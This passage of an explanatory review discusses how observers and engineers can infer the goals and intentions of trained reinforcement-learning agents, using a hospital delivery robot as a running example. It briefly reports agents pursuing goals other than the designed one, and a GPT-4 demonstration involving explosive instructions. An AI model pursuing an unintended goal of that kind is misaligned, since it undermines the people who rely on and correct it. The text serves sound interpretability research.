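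A better solution is to watch the agent in different environments. If the hospital moves the medicine locker to just inside the ward, or blocks the door and opens another entrance, the two robots will go to different places. Armstrong and Mindermann report an earlier result that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition rules removes this kind of ambiguity. Only the scale of the rewards and any constant added to all of them remain ambiguous, which is harmless.

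In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a related result for agents with *entropy regularisation*, a training method that rewards an agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. This randomness helps an observer work out what the agent values. If the robot always turns right, an observer learns only that it values the right turn more. If it turns right 80% of the time and the observer knows β, he can also calculate how much more.

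That still leaves many possible rewards in a single environment, but Cao and colleagues show how to resolve the ambiguity by observing an agent with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. For example, a right turn could lead to 8.1 points on the next step or 10 points on the third, and with a discount factor of 0.9, both are worth 8.1. With a factor of 0.5, the first is still worth 8.1 but the second is worth only 2.5, so an observer could tell which it was from the robot's choices.

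These theorems show that behaviour can identify a reward under the right conditions, but the hospital may not be able to create those conditions. The porter can't change the discount factor, and although an engineer could retrain the robot with a different one, the new network might have learned a different goal. Changing the environment is easier, but the theorems assume that the robot acts well by the same standard in every environment. A trained network may be incompetent in a corridor unlike any it has seen. The observer then has to decide whether its strange behaviour comes from a strange goal or bad planning.

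### An odd goal or poor planning

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't settle this. They were concerned with machines that infer what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any agent with a policy. They divide the agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the agent's skill, bias and bad habits. An observer who knows only π has one equation with two unknowns, and for any reward at all there is a planner that produces the observed policy. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward and always gives the same policy. The hospital robot could therefore fit any of the following descriptions:

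| What it values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Delivering medicine | Plans well |
| Preventing deliveries | Does the opposite of what its reward calls for |
| Nothing | Follows its rules regardless of reward |
| Doing whatever its policy does in each state | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

All four robots make the same movements in every corridor. Further environments don't help, because the descriptions agree there as well.

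Choosing the simplest description would not reliably identify the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward is enough to calculate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two descriptions in the table need hardly anything beyond the policy, so they are about as simple as a description can be. This is true even if "delivers medicine, plans well" has a very short program, because that program is also a short way to write down the policy. The description with the reversed goal adds only a couple of minus signs.

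They acknowledge an unresolved problem in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. They therefore call their main claims about simplicity semi-formal and restrict them to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

The result also doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the robot, since all the descriptions give the same predictions. A porter who knows the robot's whole policy can push his bed down the corridor without knowing which description is true. The result does matter to someone who wants to help the robot or change it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if a helper can't rule out any reward, every course of action falls short of the best possible result under some reward by at least half of the largest possible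 shortfall.

Their solution is to add *normative assumptions* about the agent's goals or rationality, which observation can't supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The models in the maze experiments, for example, assume that the alien usually takes short routes to wherever it is going. Some researchers have instead modelled particular failings, such as short-sightedness or the bias that comes from planning in stages. The latter would explain why a robot with sub-goals leaves the ward by the nearest door even when another door leads to the pharmacy.

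An engineer can base these assumptions about a trained agent on more than common sense. Training that rewards deliveries is very unlikely to produce a robot that tries to prevent them but is bad at it. The engineer can also read the reward function and give the designed goal a high prior probability, though not certainty, since agents trained to collect coins or open chests have ended up pursuing something else. The porter doesn't know any of this unless someone tells him.

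Changing the situation can then test the hypotheses that remain. Suppose an engineer leaves the locker open to find out whether key cards are a means or an end for the robot, and it fetches a card anyway. If she considered three explanations equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Hypothesis | Assumed probability of fetching a card | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|
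| Cards are a means, and the robot detects the open locker | 0.1 | 6% |
| Cards are a final goal | 0.9 | 53% |
| Cards are a means, but the robot doesn't detect the open locker | 0.7 | 41% |

The test nearly eliminates the first hypothesis but barely separates the other two, an odd goal and a failure to perceive. Putting out ten cards for one closed locker would separate them better, but if the robot took all ten, someone could still suggest that it can't count. Each behavioural experiment rules out particular explanations, but no series of them can rule out every combination of goal and planner. An engineer could get evidence beyond behaviour by opening up the network and checking whether anything inside it changes when the locker opens.

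### What sub-goals and switches add

A trip has many more possible explanations if the robot's goal can contain sub-goals or change over time. Suppose the robot could be going to the pharmacy, the ward, the charger or the cabinet. If it has one fixed goal, there are four possibilities. Allowing one stop at another of these places on the way adds 12 more. Allowing one change of goal at any point during a ten-step trip adds another 108. Many of these will fit a given path badly, but several may fit it equally well.

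A robot that drives up to the cabinet and then turns back towards the ward, for example, may have completed a sub-goal or dropped the pharmacy as its goal. Watching repeated trips helps to tell which only if the starting point varies. If the robot starts from the same place every morning and always turns round at the cabinet, it may be collecting a card there, or a signal near the cabinet may be making it switch goals. Starting it somewhere else would distinguish these explanations, because a robot with a sub-goal at the cabinet will go out of its way to get there, while one that switches goals whenever it happens to pass the cabinet will not.

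Switches also undermine methods that infer a reward from behaviour, because they normally assume a fixed reward. Suppose the robot is in a hurried mode on half its trips, when it always takes the direct route, and in a careful mode on the other half, when it always takes the detour. An observer who combines all the trips and assumes one noisily rational agent will conclude that the robot values the two routes equally. The observer would then expect the robot to take the detour less often if building work made that route slightly longer. But the robot might not change its behaviour at all, because it never takes the detour in the hurried mode and would still prefer it in the careful mode.

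The order of the trips can reveal the two modes, especially if each lasts for several trips. A long log could also show how often the robot switches and what usually happens just before. Engineers can summarise the log in a *policy graph*, which links the situations an agent encounters to what it does next. This information improves the porter's prior for today's trip, but he still can't tell which goal is active if the cause of the switch is hidden.

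## What it would mean for such an agent to intend something

So far, "goal" has meant anything that organises the robot's behaviour at a given time. Dazeley and colleagues use "intention" in much the same way, for an agent's current goal or objective, but the everyday meaning is narrower. Suppose the robot stops at the cabinet for a key card and blocks the corridor, making a porter wait with a patient in a bed. He would probably say the robot meant to get the card and didn't mean to hold him up, although it did both by stopping. Whether he is right depends on what an intention is. Philosophers and computer scientists have explained it in terms of commitment, prediction and causation.

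### Commitment to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treated intentions as parts of plans. Someone who wants two things can keep weighing them against each other, but someone who intends to do one has settled the matter. She doesn't reconsider without good reason, works out how to do it, and rules out conflicting options. People need such commitments because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others. A robot that intended to fetch a card in this sense would stop comparing the errand with a trip to the charger, plan a route to the cabinet, and turn down any job that would keep it from getting there.

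Cohen and Levesque expressed this idea in formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their theory centres on an agent that keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never will. In a more flexible version, the agent can also drop the goal once its reason for having it is gone. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) summarise the theory as requiring the agent to have a plan that it justifiably believes will bring about the outcome. They point out that the logic can't represent how much an agent values anything, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

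Some systems that researchers describe as having goals would fail this test. In a manager–worker system, for example, the manager replaces each target after a fixed number of steps, even if the worker is about to reach it.

### Success in prediction

Under Dennett's intentional stance, the porter may say that the robot intends to fetch a card if this helps him predict what it does. He doesn't need to know whether the robot has a plan. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a goal-directedness score that measures how much attributing a goal helps with prediction.

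Predictions from ordinary days can't always distinguish an intended outcome from a side effect. If the corridor is narrow and the robot blocks it every time it stops for a card, "it wants a card" and "it wants to block the corridor" predict the same stops, so they get the same score. To tell them apart, the hospital could move the cabinet into an alcove, where the robot could take a card without getting in anyone's way.

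A defender of Dennett can reply that a good ascription should also predict what the robot would do in situations that haven't arisen. This is reasonable, but it brings the view close to a causal one, because whether an ascription is good now depends mainly on how the robot would respond to a change.

### What the robot would do if the outcome were certain

According to the causal definitions, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been certain anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave a definition of this kind, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revised. The newer version starts from a causal model of the world as the agent believes it to be. The agent follows a policy π and has a utility U. A *setting* fixes all the chance facts outside the agent's control. By following π, the agent intentionally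 causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if:

1. O is part of a set of variables Y, each variable in Y has a set of settings w in which its outcome will be held fixed, and e is one of those settings for every variable in O.
2. There is another policy π′, from a reference set of policies the agent could have followed, such that E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in w at the values it would have under π].
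3. No smaller choice of Y or w satisfies this inequality.

Suppose the robot can stop at the cabinet on its way to the locker or skip it. If it stops, it delivers the medicine on the eighth step, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.8. Skipping the cabinet saves two steps, but without a card the locker stays shut and the trip is worth nothing.

| What someone guarantees | Value of skipping the cabinet | At least as good as stopping (4.8)? |
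|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The robot has a card | 5.9 | Yes |
| The corridor is blocked | 0 | No |
| Both | 5.9 | Yes, but the card alone is enough |

The robot therefore intends to get the card, as a means of delivering the medicine. Blocking the corridor is a side effect, because the robot would have no reason to skip the cabinet even if the blockage were guaranteed. The third condition rules out the last row, which would otherwise count the blockage as intended. Lawyers call this kind of intent *direct intent*. They also recognise *indirect intent*, which covers side effects that were almost certain to follow. Under that definition, a porter who complains that the robot blocked him "knowingly" may have a case.

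Ward and colleagues revise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, under which an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible, even if it can't affect that outcome. They illustrate the problem with a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program the most reward, but the program can't make this happen. Under the earlier definition, it would intend only this outcome and not the ordinary viewing that it does cause. Under the revised definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its choice affects.

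### Choices that the modeller makes

The answer still depends on which variables the model has. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas with a single variable for both, the bystander intends the death. Similarly, if "standing at the cabinet" and "blocking the corridor" are one variable, the robot intends to block the corridor, because guaranteeing the blockage would also guarantee the card.

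Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable can appropriately represent two events if the agent can't imagine one without the other. Whether a robot can imagine them separately depends partly on its sensors. If it never registers people waiting behind it, its model doesn't include a blocked corridor, so it can't intend to block the corridor.

The modeller must also decide which alternatives to compare the agent's action with. When the robot's weight on delivery is 0.7, it drives through the waiting area instead of taking the slower service passage. It does this to deliver the medicine if the alternative is staying in the pharmacy, but only to arrive sooner if the alternative is the service passage, which also leads to the ward. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with a man who chooses between two jobs with equal pay. He takes one for the money if the alternative is no job,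 but not if the alternative is the other job. An explanation of the robot's intention should therefore include what it might have done instead.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives an odd result when an agent values something both for itself and as a means. In their example, a student values good grades and also the job that they lead to. If the grades were guaranteed, she would stop studying, since the job would follow, so the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Similarly, a robot that had come to value cards for their own sake as well as for deliveries would, by this definition, intend to get the card but not to deliver the medicine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values in the grades from the grades themselves. To do the same for a trained network, someone would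 first have to discover that it valued cards in both ways.

### Testing for intention from outside

An agent's beliefs are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of behaviour. An engineer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes what it does. For example, the engineer could hand the robot a card and see whether it still visits the cabinet. *Discovering Agents*, a 2023 paper by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, uses interventions to find out whether a system contains an agent at all.

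Ward and colleagues apply their test to the agents trained on the coin game. The original agent ignored the coin even when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the end. The agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, which counts as evidence that it intended to get the coin. A complete test would also have to check combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

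Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and belief-based definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy after every possible intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents don't meet these conditions, and the intervention may have other effects. In one demonstration, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him, because its behaviour changed when he already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

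An engineer could make the same mistake with the robot. If she walks up to hand it a card, it may register a near miss and give safety more weight. It would then change its route for a reason unrelated to the card.

### Three difficult agents

The accounts disagree most about agents that lack something people normally have when they intend to do something. One such robot chooses its sub-goal again at every step, another switches objectives when a number crosses a threshold, and a third learned its policy by Q-learning, without a model of what its actions lead to.

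| Robot | Is it committed? | Does a goal predict its behaviour? | Does it respond when the outcome is certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its sub-goal at every step | Not to the sub-goal | Yes, though a sub-goal may hold for only one step | Yes |
| Switches objectives at a threshold | Yes, if it switches rarely and for a reason | Only if the observer knows the active objective | Yes, but to different outcomes in each mode |
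| Learned without a model | No | Yes, in familiar situations | Only if it has learned what to do in the new state |

The robot that keeps choosing may look committed, because each step towards the cabinet leaves less work to do and so fetching the card usually remains the best option. An engineer could test for commitment by making another option slightly better. Suppose fetching the card is worth 6 and the value of a trip to the charger suddenly rises from 5.9 to 6.1. This robot would turn round, whereas a committed one would carry on because the difference is too small to justify reconsidering.

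The more flexible robot does well on the causal test for the same reason. If a nurse delivers the medicine herself while the robot is on its way to the cabinet, the robot immediately switches to another task. A robot that finishes every subtask it starts would still fetch the card. The more flexible robot is therefore a better example of acting for a reason, but a porter would find it harder to predict where it will be in a minute.

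Ward and colleagues say their definition includes commitment, because the agent chooses a whole policy and its future decisions follow from that policy. This is a much weaker kind of commitment than Bratman meant. A policy can involve choosing again at every step, so any robot with a fixed network would be committed in this sense.

Under the causal definition, the threshold robot's intention changes with the weight on delivery. When the weight is 0.7, the direct route scores 5.2 and the detour 4.6. If the detour were guaranteed to be as fast as the direct route, it would score 6.7, more than the direct route, so the robot takes the direct route in order to arrive quickly. When the weight is 0.5, the detour scores 3 and the direct route 2. If the direct route were guaranteed to be as safe as the detour, it would score 4.5, more than the detour, so the robot takes the detour in order to be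 safe. The definition can cover both cases in one policy because the weight is part of the setting.

Whether this robot is committed depends on why it switches. People also reconsider their plans after a near miss, and Cohen and Levesque's flexible version allows for that. But if the weight kept drifting back and forth across 0.625, the robot would change its route for no reason anyone could give.

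The robot's goal-directedness score depends on whether the observer knows the weight. If the robot spends half its trips in each mode, an observer who assumes one goal can predict no better than chance, so that goal scores 0. An observer who knows the weight predicts every trip, which gives the maximum score of 0.69. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so the low score is due to what the observer doesn't know.

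If someone hands a card to the robot that learned without a model, it goes straight to the locker, because it has learned what to do in the state "holding a card". But if someone leaves the locker open, the robot still fetches a card, because it has never been in that state and its sensors may not register it. By the behavioural test, it seems to intend to get the card in the first experiment but not to open the locker in the second. The robot can respond correctly to a change without representing any outcome, as long as the change puts it in a familiar state.

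The robot would probably stop fetching cards if the hospital retrained it with every locker open, but it would then be following a different policy.

### The argument from habit

Dazeley and colleagues' remark that an agent with no model of its surroundings learns a habit and not a goal suggests a more general argument:

- An agent intends an outcome only if it represents that outcome.
- An agent trained without a model represents no outcomes.
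- Therefore, such an agent intends nothing.

A test from psychology makes this more persuasive. Psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing, they call the pressing a habit. The Q-learning robot behaves like a rat that keeps pressing. If the ward no longer needs medicine and deliveries stop earning points, the robot's Q-values at the fork still favour turning right. Even after a delivery earns nothing, only the value of the last step changes, so the robot turns right again on the next trip.

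A robot with a model can adjust at once to a change in reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the states that follow each action and another of the reward in each state. It chooses an action by calculating the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead. If an engineer changed the reward for a delivery to zero, a robot using R-Max would take this into account at the next fork.

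Some philosophers support the claim that intention requires representing outcomes. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, goes further and treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as essential to being an agent.

Butlin disagrees about agency. He counts a system as an agent if it learned to act as it does through a process that is sensitive to how its actions affect what happens later. His clearest case is Monte Carlo control. A program follows a policy many times, averages the total reward that came after each choice, and shifts its policy towards the choices with the highest averages. It learns to act in ways that lead to reward without ever representing which state an action leads to. Butlin contrasts this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet learned from the right answer for each picture, and its answers had no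 effect on which picture came next, so training could not reward it for influencing what happened later.

This lets the robot have goals without representing them. Training reinforced the stop at the cabinet because it led to the card, while the blocked corridor contributed nothing to the reward, so only the card counts as a goal.

However, Butlin describes the most basic form of agency and explicitly sets planning aside, so one can accept that the robot has a goal in his sense and still deny that it intends anything. His account also makes agency depend on history. If an engineer trained a second network to copy the robot's recorded actions, it could move exactly the same way without being an agent. That may be the right view of agency, but someone trying to get past the robot would face the same movements either way.

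The claim that agents trained without a model represent no outcomes is weaker. "Without a model" describes how engineers built and trained the agent, but a network can develop representations that nobody designed, as the Sokoban agent did. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) describes reinforcement learning in general as choosing actions "in light of a predictive world model". This description fits R-Max, but researchers have to find out whether it fits a given model-free network.

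Theoretical evidence also counts against the claim. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent whose behaviour stays close to optimal under a wide enough range of interventions must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. If the robot skipped the cabinet when the locker was open, took one card out of ten and stopped delivering when deliveries became worthless, it would be hard to argue that it represented no outcomes. The result doesn't apply to a robot that copes only with situations like those in its training.

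The comparison with habits in animals is also disputed. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that the usual pairing of habits with model-free learning needs revision. A habit could be just a tendency to repeat what one has done before in the same situation, without estimating the action's value. A Q-learning robot estimates the values of its actions, so its behavior would not be merely habitual in this sense.

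If intending something requires representing it, a robot that stores its Q-values in a table doesn't intend to deliver the medicine, because nothing in the table represents the medicine reaching the ward. "It turned right in order to deliver the medicine" is then true only as an account of how the robot learned to turn right. We can't tell whether the same holds for a robot controlled by a neural network until someone has looked for representations of outcomes in the network and tested whether they affect what the robot does.

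### What an explanation has to establish

Suppose the robot's screen displays "Fetching a card to open the locker". If the message expresses a commitment, the porter can rely on it for the rest of the errand. To justify the message, the hospital would have to show that the robot keeps to the errand when a slightly better option appears, but drops it when the cabinet is empty or somebody else has delivered the medicine. A robot that chooses again at every step could truthfully display only what it is doing now.

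If the message is a prediction, it has to forecast the robot's movements better than rival descriptions do, preferably on trips that weren't used to choose the description. This evidence is the easiest to collect because a log of ordinary trips is enough, but it won't show whether the robot is pursuing something as a means or as an end.

Saying that the robot did something "to open the locker" is a causal claim. An engineer can check it with the open-locker test, but she also has to decide what the robot could have done instead and rule out that her intervention changed the robot's objective. If the robot can't detect an open locker, she has to look for the answer in its software or its network.

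## Explanations drawn from the agent's goal structure

An engineer can see much more of the hospital robot than a porter can. She can read its software's variables, record extra data during training, and watch or change its network's activity as it drives. But first she has to decide what an explanation should contain. An explanation such as "It turned left because the left turn had the higher Q-value" may be true, but it won't help the people near the robot.

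### Levels of explanation

Dazeley and colleagues sort explanations by how much intention each one attributes to the agent, using a scheme adapted from the study of animal behaviour. If the robot turns off before the waiting area and takes the service passage, explanations at each level give a different kind of reason for that choice.

| Level | What explains the action | Possible explanation of the detour |
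|---|---|---|
| Reaction | What the agent has just perceived | The camera image gave this turn the highest score |
| Current goal | The active goal or objective, and why it is active | Safety has priority after a near miss |
| Social | What the agent predicts other people will do | A porter is about to bring a bed through |
| Cultural | What the agent's model of other people says they expect | Robots here should give way to patients |

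A 2021 survey of the field found that most research on explaining reinforcement learning was at the reaction level, explaining an action by the input that prompted it. One common method highlights the parts of a camera image that most affected the agent's choice. This could show an engineer that a robot reacted to a cabinet, but the highlighted image might look much the same whether the robot was driving to the cabinet or steering round it.

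Dazeley and colleagues propose that an agent should explain itself in a conversation, starting at the highest level and moving down until the listener is satisfied. It should first check what the question assumes. If someone asks a robot why it didn't catch a ball, and the robot never detected one, it should go straight to explaining what it perceived. Similarly, if a nurse asks why the robot fetched a card for an open locker, the correct answer may be that its sensors didn't register the open door, in which case an explanation in terms of goals would mislead her.

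### From perception to action

Dazeley and colleagues connected these levels by adapting a model by the psychologists Böhm and Pfister of how people explain behaviour. In one of the model's examples, a person trips and fears injury. That passing state produces a goal (to break the fall), which produces an action (putting out a hand), which produces an outcome (a scratched hand). In the version for reinforcement learning, what the agent perceives affects its goal-selecting state, which sets the goal, which causes the action. Other people's expectations can also affect the goal-selecting state, and events outside the agent's control, such as a slipping wheel, can affect the outcome.

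Suppose someone steps in front of the robot. The software registers a near miss and lowers the weight on delivery from 0.7 to 0.5. Safety now determines the route, so the robot takes the service passage and arrives late. An explanation can leave out some of these steps. "It's late because of a near miss" may be enough for the nurse, but a porter who wants to know what the robot will do for the rest of the hour needs to hear about the changed weight.

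The framework is a proposal for research, and the survey doesn't test it on an agent. But an engineer can test each link in a particular robot. She could set the weight to 0.5 by hand, without any near miss. If the robot takes the detour, the weight affects the route. She could then cause a near miss while holding the weight at 0.7. If the robot still takes the detour, the near miss also affects its route in some other way, and the explanation is incomplete.

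In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues found no examples of reinforcement-learning agents that explained a change of goal by referring to the internal state that caused it. They suggested starting with agents that already switch objectives, such as those that use Q-steering to keep their average rewards near a target. For example, the steering robot described earlier took the direct route on its fourth trip because its average delivery score had fallen to 8, below the target of 8.2. Both numbers are in its software, so a short template could turn them into a sentence explaining the choice.

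Some later systems provide parts of such an explanation. The cat-feeding robot's record of which policy is in control shows its current goal, but not why it changes goals. The agent that apologises before a switch gives its reason for switching without stating the new objective.

### What a designer can make readable

Sub-goals are easiest to report when a designer has written them into the program. The stack in Dietterich's taxi program lists the active subtask and the larger tasks it serves. If a program also logs the condition that started each subtask, it can explain the choice, for example that a robot is fetching a card because it has none and the locker is shut. The explanation is grounded because anyone with access to the log can check it. By contrast, the log in a manager–worker system would contain only lists of numbers.

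For objectives, the corresponding technique is *reward decomposition*, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed in 2019. As Yau and colleagues describe it, the method splits the reward into parts and uses them to show why the agent prefers one action to another. With two parts, the Q-value is a sum:

Q(s, a) = Q_delivery(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a)

The following table applies this to the robot's two routes, with each part already multiplied by its weight.

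| | Delivery part | Safety part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight on delivery 0.7** | | | |
| Direct route | 7.0 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Detour | 4.9 | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| Detour minus direct | −2.1 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| **Weight on delivery 0.5** | | | |
| Direct route | 5.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Detour | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Detour minus direct | −1.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

At a weight of 0.5, the robot can report that the detour lost 1.5 points for delivery but gained 2.5 for safety. That explains the choice of route but not the switch, because the detour scored better on safety at both weights and the unweighted scores didn't change. To explain why it took a different route on Tuesday, the robot also has to report that the weight changed, and why.

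The decomposition also depends on the designer's categories. If the safety reward covers both collisions and spilt medicine, "it was safer" could refer to either. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, point out that Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their method for practitioners rather than for people who use robots.

They propose giving users the probability that an action will lead to success. A robot might then say that it went left because this had a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal, instead of reporting a Q-value of −0.181. They compared three ways to obtain this probability:

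- The *memory-based* method counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and how many of those times it went on to succeed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability.
- The *learning-based* method learns the probability alongside the Q-values, which takes less memory.
- The *introspection-based* method calculates it from the Q-values with a logarithm.

In simulated navigation and object-sorting tasks, the second and third methods gave results similar to the baseline, the memory-based counts. The programs produced only the probabilities and did not yet turn them into explanations.

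A logarithm can help because discounting shrinks a reward by the same factor at every step. If a delivery earns 10 points, the robot's Q-value of 8.1 at the fork could mean a certain delivery on the third step or an 81% chance of delivery on the next step. A Q-value therefore gives some information about the prospects of success, but it can't separate the chance of success from the delay without further assumptions. It also doesn't show where the robot expects to go.

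### What Q-values leave out

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably recover this missing information from the Q-values after training. Their proof uses the small task with two equally good routes. The agent starts in state s₀ and moves up to s₁ or down to s₂. This first move earns nothing in either direction. The agent then moves up or down once more, and the run ends. Rewards are not discounted.

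| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up, to s₁ | Up | 2 |
| Up, to s₁ | Down | 1 |
| Down, to s₂ | Up | 1 |
| Down, to s₂ | Down | 2 |

After either first move, the agent can still get at most 2, so Q(s₀, up) = Q(s₀, down) = 2. One agent may plan to go up twice and another to go down twice, yet both store the same value for the starting state. The problem gets worse in longer tasks, where many routes can contribute to one number.

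From this example, Yau and colleagues conclude that whenever several policies are optimal, the agent's expectations cannot be interpreted afterwards. In their abstract, they say more broadly that general methods for such explanations are impossible in traditional reinforcement learning. The proof supports this for methods that rely on the values alone, but an engineer often has other information as well.

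Someone who has the whole table of Q-values and knows where each move leads can predict the agent's route, except when the agent must choose between equally good moves. For example, if the agent moves up, she can look up s₁, see that moving up again is worth 2 and moving down only 1, and predict that it will go up. If she only wants to know the chance of success, the tie doesn't matter, because both routes succeed. If the agent is a neural network, its internal activity may contain information about the route that its Q-values leave out.

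An observer could run the agent in a simulator and record where it goes. This is often the best way to predict its behaviour, but it doesn't always explain it. The agent may have chosen an action because its training led it to expect something that won't happen. The explanation is then that mistaken expectation, not the outcome the simulator shows.

### A record of expected visits

To preserve these expectations, Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a belief map, H, which records the discounted visits it expects after each action. H and the Q-values have matching update rules:

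Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value there, and α sets how far each step moves the old estimate. The only real difference between the rules is that the second replaces the reward r with 1(s, a), a table with a 1 for the state and action that have just occurred and zeros everywhere else. The second rule therefore adds up visits instead of rewards.

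For the trained robot at the fork with medicine on board, the map for a right turn would contain three entries.

| Expected step | Entry in H | Reward | Entry × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right at the fork | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive on towards the ward | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the ward and deliver | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 |

The products add up to 8.1, which is the Q-value of turning right. Yau and colleagues call a map *consistent* if this works for every state and action:

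sum of H × reward = Q

They prove that the condition holds throughout training if the agent stores both records in tables that start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. Both sides of the condition start at zero, and each update does the same arithmetic to both. Suppose α is 0.1 and the robot makes its first delivery. The Q-value of the last step rises from 0 to 1, while the matching entry in H rises from 0 to 0.1. Multiplying 0.1 by the reward of 10 gives 1, which equals the Q-value.

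In the small task with two routes, the map for moving up lists two upward moves, and the map for moving down lists two downward moves. Both maps add up to 2, but the listed moves make the difference between them visible.

Yau and colleagues found the same ambiguity in an agent trained on Dietterich's taxi task. When they compared the maps for its best and second-best actions, they found two equally good routes. Early in a trip, the map overlaid several possible routes, including the journeys to and from the passenger, but it narrowed to a single path as the taxi approached its goal.

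The blackjack agent that stopped drawing too early shows why a record of expectations can be more useful than a simulation. The player's cards add up to 7 and the dealer shows a 5. One card can't make the player go bust, but the player may need several more, and the agent's map exaggerated the chance of eventually going bust. Simulating the game gave a more accurate forecast but didn't reveal this mistaken expectation.

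A belief map doesn't separate what an agent intends from what it expects. When the robot stops at the cabinet, a detailed enough map would list both holding a card and blocking the corridor. Neither earns a reward, so multiplying by the reward doesn't distinguish them. To find out which one the robot stopped for, the engineer still has to guarantee one of them and see whether the robot changes its behaviour.

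The maps are also large. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so an agent needs 3,000 Q-values. A full belief map needs 3,000 entries for each Q-value, or 9 million in total. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping concepts that people use, rather than every state. For chess, the map might show that a move should lead to a pinned knight. For the hospital robot, it could show that a turn should lead to "medicine on the ward", but someone would first have to teach the program to recognise that concept.

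The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. A second network estimates H, and both networks start with random values, so the condition fails from the beginning. Yau and colleagues report that the method still gave useful results. An engineer can compare H × reward with Q. A large difference would reveal an error, but a match doesn't prove that the map is right. In the task with two routes, swapping the maps for going up and going down would still make both add up to 2. Yau and colleagues warn that attributing the wrong intention to an agent could lead people to "correct" it in harmful ways or to blame the wrong party for an accident.

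### Reading a goal from a network

Many trained agents have neither a stack of subtasks nor a belief map. To find out whether such an agent's network contains goals or plans anyway, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. An engineer could record the network's activity on a thousand of the robot's trips, label each trip "ward" or "charger", and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new trips, the activity contains information about where the robot is going.

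But the robot may not use that information to choose its destination. For example, it may always carry medicine to the ward and go to the charger with an empty tray. The probe could then be perfectly accurate by detecting the weight on the tray, even if the robot steers by its battery level. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments to make the general point that being able to decode information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

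The engineer can test this directly with an intervention. She changes the activity that the probe reads as "ward" so that the probe reads it as "charger", and leaves everything else alone. If the robot then turns towards the charger, that activity affects where it goes. If it carries on to the ward, the probe was probably reading activity that doesn't affect the robot's route, although the network may also store the goal in other places that she didn't change.

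The edit also has to be selective, because a large enough disturbance will change any robot's behaviour. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers* compares its edits with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. In the hospital, a "charger" edit should send the robot to the charger without making it hit the wall on the way, while a random edit of the same size should not have this effect.

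### Steering the maze network

In 2023, Mini and colleagues intervened in this way on the network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Editing one or all of its eleven cheese-tracking channels often redirected the agent.

They measured this by the average probability per step that the agent would follow the direct path to a chosen square. Averaged over all the squares in small mazes without cheese, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from its usual route to the corner.

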